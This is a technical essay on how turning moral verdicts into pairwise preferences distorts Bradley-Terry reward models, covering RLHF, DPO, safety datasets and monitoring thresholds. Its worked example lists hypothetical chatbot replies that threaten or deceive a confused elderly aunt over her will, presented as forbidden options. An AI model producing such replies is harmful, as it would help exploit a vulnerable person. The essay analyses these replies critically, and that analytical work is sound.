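# What reward models lose when moral verdicts are converted into pairwise preferences

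## How does a moral verdict become training data for a reward model?

A reward model learns to give a response a numerical score. Developers use these scores to train language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, or to filter the models' output. Most reward models learn from pairwise preferences, which are records of which of two responses someone judged better, not of how good either one is. Moral judgments are often about a single act, which people can call forbidden, permissible or required without comparing it to another. To teach a reward model about right and wrong from preference data, someone has to convert these judgments into judgments about pairs, and the conversion may lose some of what the original judgments contained.

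### Verdicts, ratings and comparisons

A moral verdict places one act in a category. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) sets out the traditional scheme, in which every possible act falls into exactly one of three categories: obligatory, impermissible or optional. An act is obligatory if not doing it is impermissible, and optional if a person may either do it or not do it. Strictly, "permissible" covers both obligatory and optional acts, since a person may do anything they must do. In everyday speech it usually means allowed but not required, which is its sense in the trio forbidden, permissible, required.

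An absolute rating is a score or label for one item, such as a verdict or a mark out of five. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook on training language models, gives a typical scale from 1 for "very poor" to 5 for "excellent". A pairwise preference contains less information because it records only which of two items is preferred. Lambert's lecture slides for the book, *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, show an example of each. In the first, an annotator gives a sentence about Paris four out of five. In the second, an annotator compares two answers about Paris and reports that B is better than A, but we can't tell from this whether B is good.

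These forms of judgment yield different kinds of measurement. The standard classification, from the psychologist S. S. Stevens's *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946), sorts scales by how much one can change the numbers without losing information. On a nominal scale the numbers are only names, like those on football shirts, and can be replaced with any others as long as different classes keep different labels. An ordinal scale adds order. The Mohs scale of mineral hardness, the example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science*, runs from 1 to 10, but the steps between the numbers have no fixed size. On an interval scale, such as Celsius, the steps are equal, but the zero is a convention. Only a ratio scale, such as length in meters, has a natural zero.

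The verdicts "forbidden", "permissible" and "required" are at least nominal categories, but they are only partly ordered. Forbidden acts rank below the rest, but "required" does not mean "better than permissible". In an example from the encyclopedia's entry on deontic logic, someone must return a friend's car by noon, and buying the friend dinner as well would be beyond the call of duty. Returning the car is required and the dinner is optional, yet the person who does both has done better than the person who only returns the car.

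Ratings are usually ordinal, so the step from "very poor" to "poor" may not be as large as the step from "good" to "excellent". Stevens thought that most scales in psychology were ordinal, and that averaging scores on them was strictly improper, though often fruitful.

Pairwise comparisons also give only a ranking, if they are consistent with one another. Getting something like an interval scale from them requires assuming that how often people choose one item over another reflects the size of the gap between them. The Bradley-Terry model, the statistical model behind most reward models, makes this assumption. It uses only the differences between scores, so adding the same constant to every score changes nothing, and the scores have no natural zero. This is harmless for temperature, but morality has an obvious candidate for zero, the line between acceptable and unacceptable, and the scores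 do not record where that line falls.

### From pairs to a trained model

The recipe became widely known through InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT that OpenAI described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, a 2026 tutorial by Zeng, Viano and colleagues, still presents the same sequence as standard.

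The process starts with a language model that has already learned to continue text. People write good responses to a set of prompts (about 13,000 for InstructGPT), and the model learns to imitate them. OpenAI then collected preference data by showing about 40 hired contractors four to nine responses to the same prompt and asking them to rank the responses from best to worst. Software split each ranking into every possible pair, so four responses gave six pairs and nine gave thirty-six. The contractors agreed with one another about 73 percent of the time.

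The reward model is a language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. Training adjusts the model until the preferred response in each pair tends to get the higher number. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that this procedure needs only pairs in the right order, not absolute labels.

In the last step, the language model responds to new prompts, the reward model scores each response, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely, with a penalty that keeps the language model from drifting too far from where it began. The reward model learned from pairs, but here it scores one response at a time, and the algorithm uses the score as a measure of that response's worth. Because the pairs do not fix a zero point, OpenAI's team shifted the scores so that the responses written by their contractors averaged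 zero. A score above zero therefore meant that a response was rated above the contractors' average, whether or not it was acceptable.

Developers can also use the scores as a filter. In rejection sampling, which Lambert also covers, the language model writes several answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the language model is trained further to imitate only the best. Another popular method, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains the language model on the pairs without a separate reward model. *Jais 2* (2026), which describes an Arabic-centered model, notes that DPO builds on the same Bradley-Terry model.

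One reason Lambert gives for collecting pairs is that it is far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. This is a strong argument for collecting judgments instead of demonstrations, but it doesn't favor comparisons over ratings, since a rating is also a judgment. Convenience is a better explanation, because pairs are simple to gather and fit directly into a statistical model of choice. According to Lambert's slides, almost everyone trains on pairs and keeps ratings as supplementary data. How the leading laboratories handle the details is harder to establish, because as of 2026 nobody has released an open model together with all of its human preference data and the methods used to collect them.

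### Two places where the verdict drops out

Sometimes annotators compare two actions without recording a verdict on either. In *The Ethical Decision Head* (2026), a proposal for self-driving cars, annotators compare two runs of a vehicle and indicate which was more ethically appropriate. A Bradley-Terry reward model then learns from their answers. Annotators cannot answer that both runs were fine or that both were indefensible, so someone who thinks the car did something forbidden in each run still has to choose the more appropriate one.

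What counts as "better" also depends on the instructions given to labelers. While collecting training data for InstructGPT, OpenAI told its contractors to put helpfulness to the user first, even when a user asked for something potentially harmful. Truthfulness and harmlessness took priority only in the final evaluations. The team also collected absolute labels, including a quality score from 1 to 7 and yes-or-no answers on whether a response gave harmful advice, but the reward model's training formula uses none of them. The team stopped collecting one such label, whether a response was "potentially harmful", because it required too much guessing about how people would use the text.

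Other projects start with a verdict, and a later step removes it. *Histoires Morales* (2025) presents a French dataset of short moral stories with actions already labeled moral or immoral. It put the moral and immoral actions into preference pairs and trained a language model on them with DPO. The model's preferences shifted after 84 examples, and after 840 it favored the moral action almost every time. With the labels swapped, it learned to favor the immoral action just as readily. Pairs are clearly an efficient way to teach a model which kind of action to favor. But the test only measured which of two actions the model rated as more likely text, so the result leaves open whether the model had learned that any action was wrong.

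The same conversion is also used to test reward models, and the way the pairs are built can obscure the moral judgments they should convey. In *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026) paired acceptable actions with unacceptable ones from two collections of moral judgments, ETHICS and Moral Stories. A reward model passed an item if it gave the acceptable action the higher score. The five models they studied closely passed between 88 and 95 percent of the items from Moral Stories. Results on everyday moral judgments from ETHICS were erratic, partly because about half of those pairs joined unrelated texts. Even among properly matched pairs, one model's pass rate rose from 39 percent to over 99 percent when the prompt included an explicit instruction.

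The same conversion happens outside ethics. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026), scientists each rated five hypotheses, and researchers converted the ratings into pairs to train a reward model. Lambert describes a common shortcut in which the developer pairs the highest-rated response with a randomly chosen lower-rated one. A five paired with a four then looks the same in the data as a five paired with a one. In some early work at Anthropic, annotators marked on an eight-point scale how strongly they preferred one response to the other, but training used only which response they preferred.

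When software converts verdicts into pairs, a developer can still recover the verdicts if the original labels were kept. If annotators only made comparisons, no verdicts were recorded, and getting them means paying for another round of labeling.

### A request about a will

Suppose a user's 86-year-old aunt has left her house to the user's cousin, and the user asks a chatbot for help persuading her to change her will in the user's favor. An annotator ranks four possible responses from best to worst. Each verdict applies to the chatbot's act of giving that response.

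| Response | What it does | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A | Suggests telling the aunt honestly, once, what the user hopes for, and leaving her to discuss it with a lawyer of her own choosing | Permissible |
| B | Drafts an honest letter arguing the user's case, with no mention of independent advice | Permissible |
| C | Drafts a letter hinting that the user's visits will stop unless she changes the will | Forbidden |
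| D | Lays out a plan to lie to her about the cousin and get her signature on a day when she is confused | Forbidden |

A stricter reader might also forbid B, and the example would work equally well. None of the four responses is required. The chatbot can give only one of them, so requiring A would mean forbidding B.

The ranking produces six pairs: A over B, A over C, A over D, B over C, B over D, and C over D. Each pair enters the dataset with the winner labeled "chosen" and the loser labeled "rejected", but without the verdicts. In the last pair, the chosen response is a veiled threat against an old woman. The label is still correct because, as Lambert stresses, "chosen" means only better than the alternatives shown, and C is less bad than D. The format also doesn't distinguish moral wrongs from bad manners. Zeng and colleagues illustrate preference data with a student who has to write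 to a professor about a late assignment, where a courteous reply is preferred to a curt one. That preference enters the data in exactly the same form as A over D.

The pairs also depend on how they are made. Someone who started from the verdicts and paired only permissible responses with forbidden ones would get four pairs, without A over B or C over D. An annotator told to put the user's wishes first might rank B above A, perhaps even C above A, and the six pairs would look just as orderly.

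### Three ways the fit could fail

How much harm the conversion does depends on what moral verdicts are, and people who distrust it may have quite different faults in mind.

Verdicts may be categorical. If so, letter C belongs to a different class from B because it threatens the aunt, and no gain in tact or usefulness would move it out of that class. A reward model would then have to represent a difference in kind as a difference in score.

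Verdicts may instead depend on an acceptability threshold. All four responses would then lie on a single scale of moral quality, and "forbidden" would mean falling below the threshold. This is the mildest of the possible faults, because the ranking would be correct and would omit only the threshold's location, somewhere between B and C.

Or the verdicts may involve incommensurable values, which cannot be measured in a common unit. Suppose the aunt made her present will after months of pressure from the cousin. One response helps the user talk her out of it to protect her, while another declines to interfere out of respect for her independence. A thoughtful annotator might find neither response better and still deny that they are equally good, which makes them incomparable options. Knowing where the threshold lay would not help, because the annotator could not rank the responses at all. Verdicts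 face a similar problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows that the traditional three-way scheme holds only if obligations never conflict, and an annotator who believes that the chatbot must both protect the aunt and leave her alone has found a conflict.

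## What does the Bradley-Terry model assume about moral judgment?

The Bradley-Terry model can exactly represent a simple division into permissible and forbidden, so the first of these three faults, which sounds the most damaging, is not a problem for it. The model's difficulties lie elsewhere and can be seen in its formula.

The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the model in 1952 as a way to rank items from paired comparisons. With r for an item's score and d for the gap between two scores, the formula is:

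P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d = r(A) − r(B)

A gap of 0 gives a probability of 50 percent, a gap of 1 gives 73 percent, and a gap of 2 gives 88 percent. Solving the formula for the gap gives ln(P / (1 − P)), the logarithm of the odds. A probability of 99 percent, or odds of 99 to 1, corresponds to a gap of ln 99, about 4.6.

To train a reward model, developers compute a loss for each recorded pair, −ln P(chosen beats rejected), and adjust the model to lower the average loss. The loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal. When they differ by 2, it is 0.13 if the chosen response scores higher and 2.13 if the rejected one does. If the model already assigns the chosen response a 99 percent chance of winning, the pair pushes the scores apart only one-fiftieth as hard as it would at 50 percent.

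### Where the formula comes from

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, spell out what must be true of annotators for this formula to hold. Each response has one fixed true score. Each annotator perceives that score plus a personal deviation, and picks the response with the higher perceived score. The choice is random only because a different annotator, with different deviations, could have received the pair.

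The Bradley-Terry formula follows if the deviations are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve on which the chance of a draw below t is exp(−e^(−t)). Response A wins if B's deviation is smaller than A's deviation plus d. When A's deviation is t, that happens with probability exp(−e^(−(t+d))). Averaging over every possible t, weighted by the Gumbel density e^(−t) exp(−e^(−t)), gives

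P(A beats B) = ∫ e^(−t) exp(−e^(−t) (1 + e^(−d))) dt

with t running over the whole number line. Substituting u = e^(−t) leaves the integral of exp(−u(1 + e^(−d))) from zero to infinity, which is 1 / (1 + e^(−d)).

Nothing about morality favors the Gumbel curve over other distributions. In 1927, the psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed a rival model with normally distributed deviations. Sun and colleagues attribute the popularity of the Bradley-Terry version to better empirical fit and mathematical convenience. The assumption that all annotators respond to the same underlying score has more moral content. Suppose one annotator thinks that hinting at an end to family visits is forbidden, and another sees it as ordinary bargaining between relatives. The model treats their disagreement as two noisy readings of a single quantity. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a theoretical survey,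 lists such differences among the ways real preferences violate the model. It also reports a proof that pairwise preferences alone cannot reveal what types of annotator produced them. Researchers need rankings of three or more responses to identify those types.

### What the formula rules out

The Bradley-Terry model gives each response in a pair a probability of being preferred, and the two probabilities always add up to one. It therefore cannot represent an annotator who declines to choose. A prediction of 50 percent could mean that two responses are equally good, that they are incomparable, or that half the annotators feel strongly one way and half the other.

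The model also gives a response the same score whatever it is compared with. The veiled threat in letter C therefore counts against it equally whether the other response is an honest letter or a plan to deceive the aunt. The probability that letter C is preferred differs between the two comparisons only because the other responses have different scores.

The model's strictest assumption is that preference odds multiply along a chain of comparisons, because the gaps between these fixed scores add up. If annotators prefer A to B by 3 to 1, and B to C by 4 to 1, they must prefer A to C by exactly 12 to 1, or about 92 percent of the time. Transitivity would only require them to prefer A to C more often than not.

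Reward models rely heavily on these assumptions because each response in their training data typically appears in only one comparison. The network has to infer a response's score from what that response shares with other texts. Sun and colleagues contrast this with a public chatbot ranking that applied the same formula to 130 language models and 1.7 million comparisons, in which each language model appeared in more than 26,000 on average.

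### Two categories fit and three do not

Suppose that annotators choose a permissible response over a forbidden one 99 percent of the time, and that they choose each response equally often when both are permissible or both are forbidden. The model reproduces these rates if every forbidden response has a score of 0 and every permissible one has a score of 4.6. In the example of the will, A and B would score 4.6 and C and D would score 0. The model would then predict that annotators choose the permissible response 99 percent of the time in each of the four pairs that contain one permissible and one forbidden response.

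If A and B each beat C 99 percent of the time, the Bradley-Terry model must give them equal scores, so it predicts that annotators will split evenly between them. Real annotators may well prefer A because it leaves the aunt more freedom, and still reject the threat, C, equally reliably against either letter. The model cannot represent both patterns.

The Bradley-Terry model no longer fits once there is a third category, even if annotators choose at random between responses in the same category. For example, responses might be admirable, merely acceptable or forbidden, and annotators might choose wrongly in 1 percent of comparisons between any two categories because they misread a text or click the wrong button. The model then needs a score gap of 4.6 between forbidden and acceptable responses, and another 4.6 between acceptable and admirable ones. The gap between forbidden and admirable responses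 must therefore be 9.2, which means odds of 99 × 99, or 9,801 to 1. The model predicts that the admirable response wins 99.99 percent of the time, but it actually wins 99 percent. Thurstone's version does no better, since it predicts more than 99.999 percent.

The mistake is tiny in percentage points, and the ranking is still correct. But the model treats every wrong choice as evidence that two responses are close in value. It therefore predicts that errors become about a hundred times rarer when the moral distance doubles, which isn't true of misclicks.

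### When everybody agrees

Clear moral cases cause a different problem, because annotators may make no errors. If no annotator chooses D over A, a larger gap between their scores always fits the data better. The loss per pair is 0.0067 at a gap of 5 and 0.00005 at a gap of 10. No finite gap brings it to zero, so the maximum-likelihood gap, the one that makes the observed choices most probable, is infinite.

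*ResponseRank* (2025), a paper on learning how strong preferences are, restates the general condition for estimating Bradley-Terry scores. The data determine the scores, up to an added constant, only if the comparisons are strongly connected, meaning that a chain of wins leads from every item to every other. If annotators apply a moral rule perfectly, forbidden responses never win against permissible ones, so no chain leads from a forbidden response to a permissible one. The model then cannot estimate how large the score gap between the two groups should be.

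In practice, the reward gap stays finite because training stops or developers limit it. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) describes runaway probabilities as a common failure of Bradley-Terry reward models and adds a penalty that keeps the best-fitting gap finite. The penalty stabilizes training, but it also partly determines the size of the gap, and it is unrelated to how wrong the act is.

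Lopsided pairs also give poor estimates of score gaps even when the preference is short of 100 percent. Sun and colleagues derive an error bound for score differences with P(1 − P) in the denominator, which is 0.25 for an evenly matched pair and about 0.01 when one response is preferred 99 percent of the time. They conclude that annotators should compare responses that are fairly close in value. This advice is awkward for moral training data, because the pairs that best show a prohibition contrast something clearly wrong with something clearly fine.

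Strong preferences can also distort predictions about other pairs. Xu and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, work through a case that closely fits the will example. Suppose that annotators compare the two permissible letters, A and B, only with the threat in C and never with each other. A beats C 99 percent of the time, and B beats C 98 percent. The model multiplies the odds along the chain and predicts that A beats B about 67 percent of the time.

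Two training runs might miss the first figure by about one percentage point in opposite directions, with one learning 99.99 percent and the other 98.01 percent. The first run then predicts that A beats B 99.5 percent of the time, and the second predicts an even split. (The paper prints 96 percent for the first run, but its own formula gives 99.5.) A trivial difference in the learned rate at which people reject a threat determines whether the reward model is nearly certain about two acceptable letters or indifferent between them. Anyone who only pairs permissible responses with forbidden ones creates this situation on purpose.

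Xu and Kankanhalli also looked for the effect in a language model. They used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct on invented preferences among dogs, cats and birds. They fixed the first animal's win rate over the second at 99 percent and varied the second's win rate over the third from 0 to 100 percent. The data never compared the first animal with the third, but comparatively small changes in the data swung the trained models from almost never choosing the first animal over the third to almost always choosing it. Some of the swings occurred where the theory did not predict them, so the experiment supports the general worry better than it supports the formula. Xu and Kankanhalli suspect that these unpredicted swings reflect the language model's existing biases and the difficulty of optimization.

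They propose modeling each ranking of three or more items as a whole, which shrinks the range of cases with extreme sensitivity. InstructGPT's contractors produced such rankings, but software then split them into pairs.

### The missing constant

Bradley-Terry scores have no natural zero. If we add a number c that depends only on the prompt to the score of every response to that prompt, the gap between A and B becomes (r(A) + c) − (r(B) + c), which equals r(A) − r(B). Every predicted probability therefore stays the same, and so does the training loss.

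If a reward model scores the four responses about the will at 5, 4, −1 and −3, for example, zero happens to separate the permissible responses from the forbidden ones. Subtracting 6 from each score gives −1, −2, −7 and −9, which fit the preference data equally well even though all are negative. The constant can also differ from prompt to prompt, so a developer who found the threshold for this request could not assume it was the same for another. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) point out in *Poolwise* that the scores of a model trained to predict ratings directly cannot be shifted freely in this way, because a shift would move them away from the ratings.

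This looks like a serious loss for moral judgment, but defenders of the standard method have a good reply. Reinforcement learning usually maximizes the average reward minus the drift penalty, which is β times the KL divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), the paper that introduced DPO, builds on a known formula for the best possible result:

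new probability of y = (starting probability of y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z

Here y is a response, and Z is the sum of the numerator over all possible responses, which makes the probabilities add up to one. Adding c to every score multiplies each numerator and Z by e^(c/β), so the factor cancels. The trained model would therefore choose among A, B, C and D in the same proportions whichever set of scores it received. Losing the constant does no harm if the only task is to choose among responses to one prompt.

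The reward gaps carry through to the trained model's behavior. Suppose the starting model is as likely to write a forbidden response as a permissible one, the gap is the 4.6 from the two-category example, and β is 1. Even the best possible model under the training objective then writes forbidden responses 1 percent of the time, which is the annotators' error rate. A smaller β would make forbidden responses far rarer, but β controls how far the model may drift from the starting model, and developers do not choose it based on how wrong the act is.

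The reply also concerns the best possible result, which real training only approaches. *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization* (2023) proves that adding the same constant to every score for a prompt changes the individual updates of PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, but not those of DPO. This difficulty seems modest, because algorithms can remove the constant. *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026), a paper on training coding agents, shows that subtracting the average score of a group of responses to the same prompt cancels it exactly.

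Adding a different constant to each prompt's scores can change which responses rank highest across prompts. The proof shows that the pairs do not determine these constants, but the constants in a trained network may still carry information. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski selected the top-scoring 30 percent of responses from a pool covering 378 prompts, then repeated the selection after subtracting each prompt's estimated average score. The subtraction did not change the ranking within any prompt, but the average helpfulness of the selected responses fell for all six reward models in the main test. For the three trained on pairs, it fell by 0.15 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4. Those models had evidently learned something useful about which prompts had better answers, perhaps because one network scores every prompt. The responses were rated for helpfulness, so whether the constants also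 track moral acceptability is an open question.

### Is the right order enough?

Defenders of the model can also drop the claim that it predicts choice probabilities accurately. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025) argue in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* that a reward model only has to rank responses correctly, which they call order consistency. If the learned scores are any increasing function of the true ones, the best response still ranks first, even if the model badly mispredicts how often annotators will choose it.

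On this view, the three-category misfit hardly matters, because the admirable response only has to score higher than the forbidden one, whether it wins 99 or 99.99 percent of the time. The training method doesn't have to be Bradley-Terry either. Sun and colleagues also train ordinary classifiers to predict whether each response won or lost its comparison, and use the output as a score. Across more than 12,000 experimental runs, they found the classifiers to be an effective alternative.

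Their proof that fitting the annotations also recovers the true order, however, requires very accurate annotations and a model that fits them almost perfectly. With one choice of constants, it guarantees that the model orders at least 86 percent of pairs correctly if the model matches 99.95 percent of the annotations and annotators are right at least 99.5 percent of the time on 95 percent of pairs. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with each other 73 percent of the time, which implies that each was right about 84 percent of the time if they were all equally accurate on every pair and made independent errors. A model may still recover the true order from such noisy annotations in practice, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

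The defence is strongest for best-of-N, a method in which developers generate several responses and keep the one with the highest score. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, prove that with a well-chosen number of candidates this method is optimal if the reward model makes few ordering errors and the goal is to win comparisons. They doubt that a true numerical reward exists when all the evidence consists of comparisons. Someone who believes that acts really are forbidden or permissible could accept this and conclude instead that comparisons are the wrong evidence. Sriraman and Block also show that making few ordering errors does not guarantee a high average true reward, if one exists.

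Reinforcement learning uses the gaps between scores as well as their order. *Before the Rollout Ends* analyzes one training algorithm and finds that distorted gaps change the weight of each pair in an update but never reverse its direction. The weights can still matter a great deal. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a reward model with a perfect ranking can train a language model arbitrarily slowly if it gives nearly equal scores to the responses the language model is likely to produce. Its experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters confirm that accuracy alone is a poor guide to how well a reward model trains a language model. Suppose a chatbot mostly writes letters like B and C, and the reward model scores B slightly above C and D far below both. Training would do little to discourage the threats, even though the order is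 perfect.

An example from *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) shows that the gaps between scores can also change the goal of training. Three options have scores of 0, 0.69 and 2.20, and the preferences among them fit the Bradley-Terry model perfectly. Suppose these are the scores of letters C, B and A. The best policy is always to give A, but the penalty for drifting from the starting model may prevent this. Suppose the remaining choice is between always giving B and a mixture that gives C two-thirds of the time and A one-third. The mixture has the higher average score, 0.73 against 0.69, so reinforcement learning favors it, even though it loses to B slightly more often than it wins and threatens the aunt whenever it gives C. If A scored 1.5 instead, the order of the three letters would be the same, but the mixture's average would fall to 0.5 and B would be the better choice. How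 much good behavior makes up for a forbidden act therefore depends on the sizes of the gaps as well as the order.

### What training recovers when the model is wrong

The order-only defence also works only if the fitted scores get the order right. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that when no set of scores can reproduce the preferences, training finds the Bradley-Terry model whose probabilities are closest to the real ones. The closest model is the one with the lowest average KL divergence, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. The scores a reward model learns therefore depend on which comparisons someone chose to collect.

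The three-category example shows how much this can matter. The true win rate is 99 percent for every cross-category pair, and only the mix of comparisons changes.

| Pairs in the data | Predicted win rate, neighboring categories | Predicted win rate, extreme categories |
|---|---|---|
| Neighboring categories only | 99% | 99.99% |
| All three kinds equally often | 98% | 99.96% |
| Almost entirely the extremes | 91% | 99% |

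In the last row, a developer who collected mostly stark contrasts gets a model that predicts annotators will prefer a forbidden response to an acceptable one 9 percent of the time, when the actual rate is 1 percent.

Pukdee and colleagues also show that the model is guaranteed to fit if the winning and losing responses for each prompt are drawn independently of each other. The right score for a response is then the logarithm of the ratio of its frequency among winners to its frequency among losers. A developer who draws winners at random from a pile of permissible responses and losers at random from a pile of forbidden ones is using this method. But if the piles don't overlap, no response is both a winner and a loser, so the scores are infinite again.

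When the Bradley-Terry model fits the preferences poorly, it can also rank the options in the wrong order, even if the preferences contain no cycles. Suppose a letter E flatters the aunt with some exaggeration. Annotators prefer E to the honest letter B 55 percent of the time because it is more persuasive. They prefer B to the threat in C 99 percent of the time, but prefer E to C only 60 percent of the time because both letters seem manipulative. The majority ranking is E, then B, then C. With equal numbers of each comparison, however, the best-fitting Bradley-Terry model ranks B first and predicts that annotators will prefer B to E about 61 percent of the time.

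Sun and colleagues' proof excludes this case by assuming that annotators choose more reliably as the gap in true value widens. Here they choose less reliably between E and C, which are at opposite ends of the ranking, than between B and C. People who attend to the kind of wrong as well as its size could easily judge this way. The model favors the honest letter with this mix of pairs, but with enough extra comparisons between E and B, the same annotators' choices would lead it to rank E first.

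## What information disappears when verdicts are turned into pairs?

Part of a verdict is lost before anyone fits a model, because the annotators never write it down. Even a reward model that predicted every comparison perfectly could not recover it. In the example of the will, we can count how much is lost.

### Counting the loss

The annotator ranked the four responses A, B, C and D from best to worst. If "acceptable" means above a threshold, five sets of verdicts fit that ranking: all four responses are acceptable, or only the top three, the top two, the top one, or none. This annotator put the threshold between B and C, but a severe annotator who put it above A, or a lax one who put it below D, would have produced the same six pairs.

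Information theory measures this loss in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. If the five positions of the threshold are equally likely, identifying the right one takes log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits, and the pairs contain none of that information. The ranking is one of 24 possible orders, worth about 4.6 bits if those are equally likely too, so the pairs keep about two-thirds of the information in the annotator's judgment. The loss is smaller when the threshold is easier to guess. If all four responses are acceptable 90 percent of the time and the other four positions are equally likely, only about 0.7 bits are lost.

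A ranking also orders responses within a category, which verdicts do not. Suppose instead that annotators compare only the verdicts, so that a permissible response beats a forbidden one and two responses with the same verdict tie. Four responses with two possible verdicts each allow 16 patterns. In 14 of them, at least one response beats another. The winner must be permissible and the loser forbidden, and the ties then determine the remaining verdicts. In the other two patterns, the responses are either all permissible or all forbidden. Both patterns produce six ties, so the comparisons cannot distinguish the best case from the worst. If all 16 patterns are equally likely, the average loss is only an eighth of a bit.

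Forced choice loses much more information because it doesn't allow ties. An annotator who considers C and D equally forbidden must still pick one, perhaps for its grammar, and the resulting pair looks exactly like a preference for an honest letter over a threat. If the annotator orders responses with the same verdict at random, the average loss rises from an eighth of a bit to about two bits, half of the information in the verdicts.

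| What the data contain | Information about two verdicts | Information about four verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| A verdict on each response | 2.0 bits | 4.0 bits |
| Comparisons with ties | 1.5 bits | 3.9 bits |
| Forced choices | 0.5 bits | 2.0 bits |

Most responses in reward-model data appear in only one comparison, so the figures for two responses are closer to practice. In that case, a forced choice keeps a quarter of the information in the verdicts. Asking many annotators about the same pair would help reveal ties if they broke them at random, because their choices would split evenly. It wouldn't help if both responses were threats and all the annotators preferred the politer one.

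### Where the loss matters

A developer who wants the best of several responses doesn't need the threshold for acceptability if at least one response is known to be acceptable. The threshold matters when all of them may be unacceptable. Suppose a chatbot drafts four letters to a user's aunt and all four threaten her. A best-of-N system returns the mildest threat because it always selects the highest-ranked response.

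Filtering training data has the same problem. *Patching LLM Like Software* (2025), a paper on correcting safety failures in language models, describes two filters for preference pairs. One keeps a pair only if the risk scores of its two responses are far enough apart. The other discards a pair if the preferred response is too risky by an absolute standard. Preferences alone don't show whether a response meets that standard, so the method needs a separate risk score.

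Monitoring is harder still, because a monitor usually has to decide whether to raise an alarm after reading one response, with no alternative to compare it with. In Meta's paper on its language model *Llama 2* (2023), adding a training term based on whether each response was safe raised the share of unsafe responses that the safety reward model caught at a fixed cutoff from 73 to 90 percent. A model's accuracy at ranking can also differ from its accuracy at classifying. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), a model trained on both comparisons and safety labels ranked 70 percent of test pairs correctly by harmfulness, but classified 86 percent of single responses correctly.

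A safety team that can read only a hundred conversations a day, for example, needs to compare risk across prompts to find the worst hundred. Under the Bradley-Terry model, adding a constant to every score for a prompt doesn't change the predicted preferences, so the pairs don't determine that constant. A score of −1 might therefore belong to a threat in one conversation and a clumsy apology in another.

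### How often are both responses unacceptable?

In the safety data for *Llama 2*, annotators had to choose between two unsafe responses in 35 percent of pairs, often enough for the lost information to matter. Both responses were safe in another 47 percent, and only the preferred response was safe in the remaining 18 percent. Meta left out pairs in which only the preferred response was unsafe. Knowing which response won doesn't reveal which of the three remaining cases a pair belongs to. Identifying the case would take another 1.49 bits on average, close to the 1.58 bits needed if all three were equally likely, as the count above assumed.

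Meta's annotators had to pick the better of two responses and rate how much better it was. Their ratings show that some forced choices carry little information. On Meta's safety test set, the safety reward model agreed with the annotators 94 percent of the time when they had rated the winner "significantly better". When they had rated it "negligibly better" or were unsure, agreement fell to 55 percent, barely above chance. Even these ratings don't show whether either response was acceptable, since a bad response can be significantly better than a terrible one.

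These figures don't describe preference data in general, because they are from 2023 and Meta told its safety annotators to concentrate on adversarial prompts. But the share is even higher in *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024), a widely used public dataset that compares responses to prompts about topics such as drugs, cybercrime and violence. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (Kumar, Smith and Yadav, 2026) used the language model GPT-4o-mini to judge both responses in 43,452 of the dataset's pairs. The model classified 82.2 percent of the chosen responses as unsafe. Nearly all of the responses rejected in favor of these were also unsafe, so both responses were unsafe in about 82 percent of the pairs.

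In the pairs from Ji and colleagues' dataset, "chosen" means the safer of the two responses, so the label can be correct even when both are dangerous. Kumar and colleagues go too far in describing the labels as "effectively inverted". The error is reading "chosen" as "safe", which the dataset doesn't require. Ji and colleagues also gave each of about 265,000 responses its own safety label, with three levels of severity for the unsafe ones. The verdict disappears only when a developer trains on the preferences and ignores the other labels.

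The same judge found nearly the reverse in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness. It classified 87.2 percent of the rejected responses as safe, and only about 5 percent of pairs had two unsafe responses. In this dataset, "rejected" mostly meant less helpful. Kumar and colleagues filtered the two datasets before merging them. Without filtering, the merged data would contain many chosen responses that are unsafe and many rejected responses that are safe.

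Verdicts added afterwards also depend heavily on the judge. *SAFER* (2025), a paper on safety training, used the classifier Llama-Guard-3-8B to filter 161,000 HH-RLHF pairs, keeping those with a safe winner and a harmful loser. That left 1,300 pairs, less than 1 percent. Kumar and colleagues' figures imply roughly 8 percent for the part of the dataset they used. Some of the gap may come from differences between the samples, but a developer who hopes to recover lost verdicts with a classifier should expect the results to vary with the classifier chosen.

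Some developers avoid the problem by discarding pairs with matching verdicts. *Holistic Automated Red Teaming for Large Language Models* (2024) describes a version of PKU-SafeRLHF with more than 300,000 pairs, of which 51,166, at most 17 percent, contained one safe and one unsafe response. The researchers trained their safety reward model on only those pairs from the dataset because adding the others made it worse on their own test set. They thought the two responses in the other pairs were often too similar in safety to teach the model much. Discarding those pairs makes "chosen" mean "safe", but it also removes any evidence that one forbidden act is worse than another. The remaining pairs are all stark contrasts, which make Bradley-Terry scores hard to estimate.

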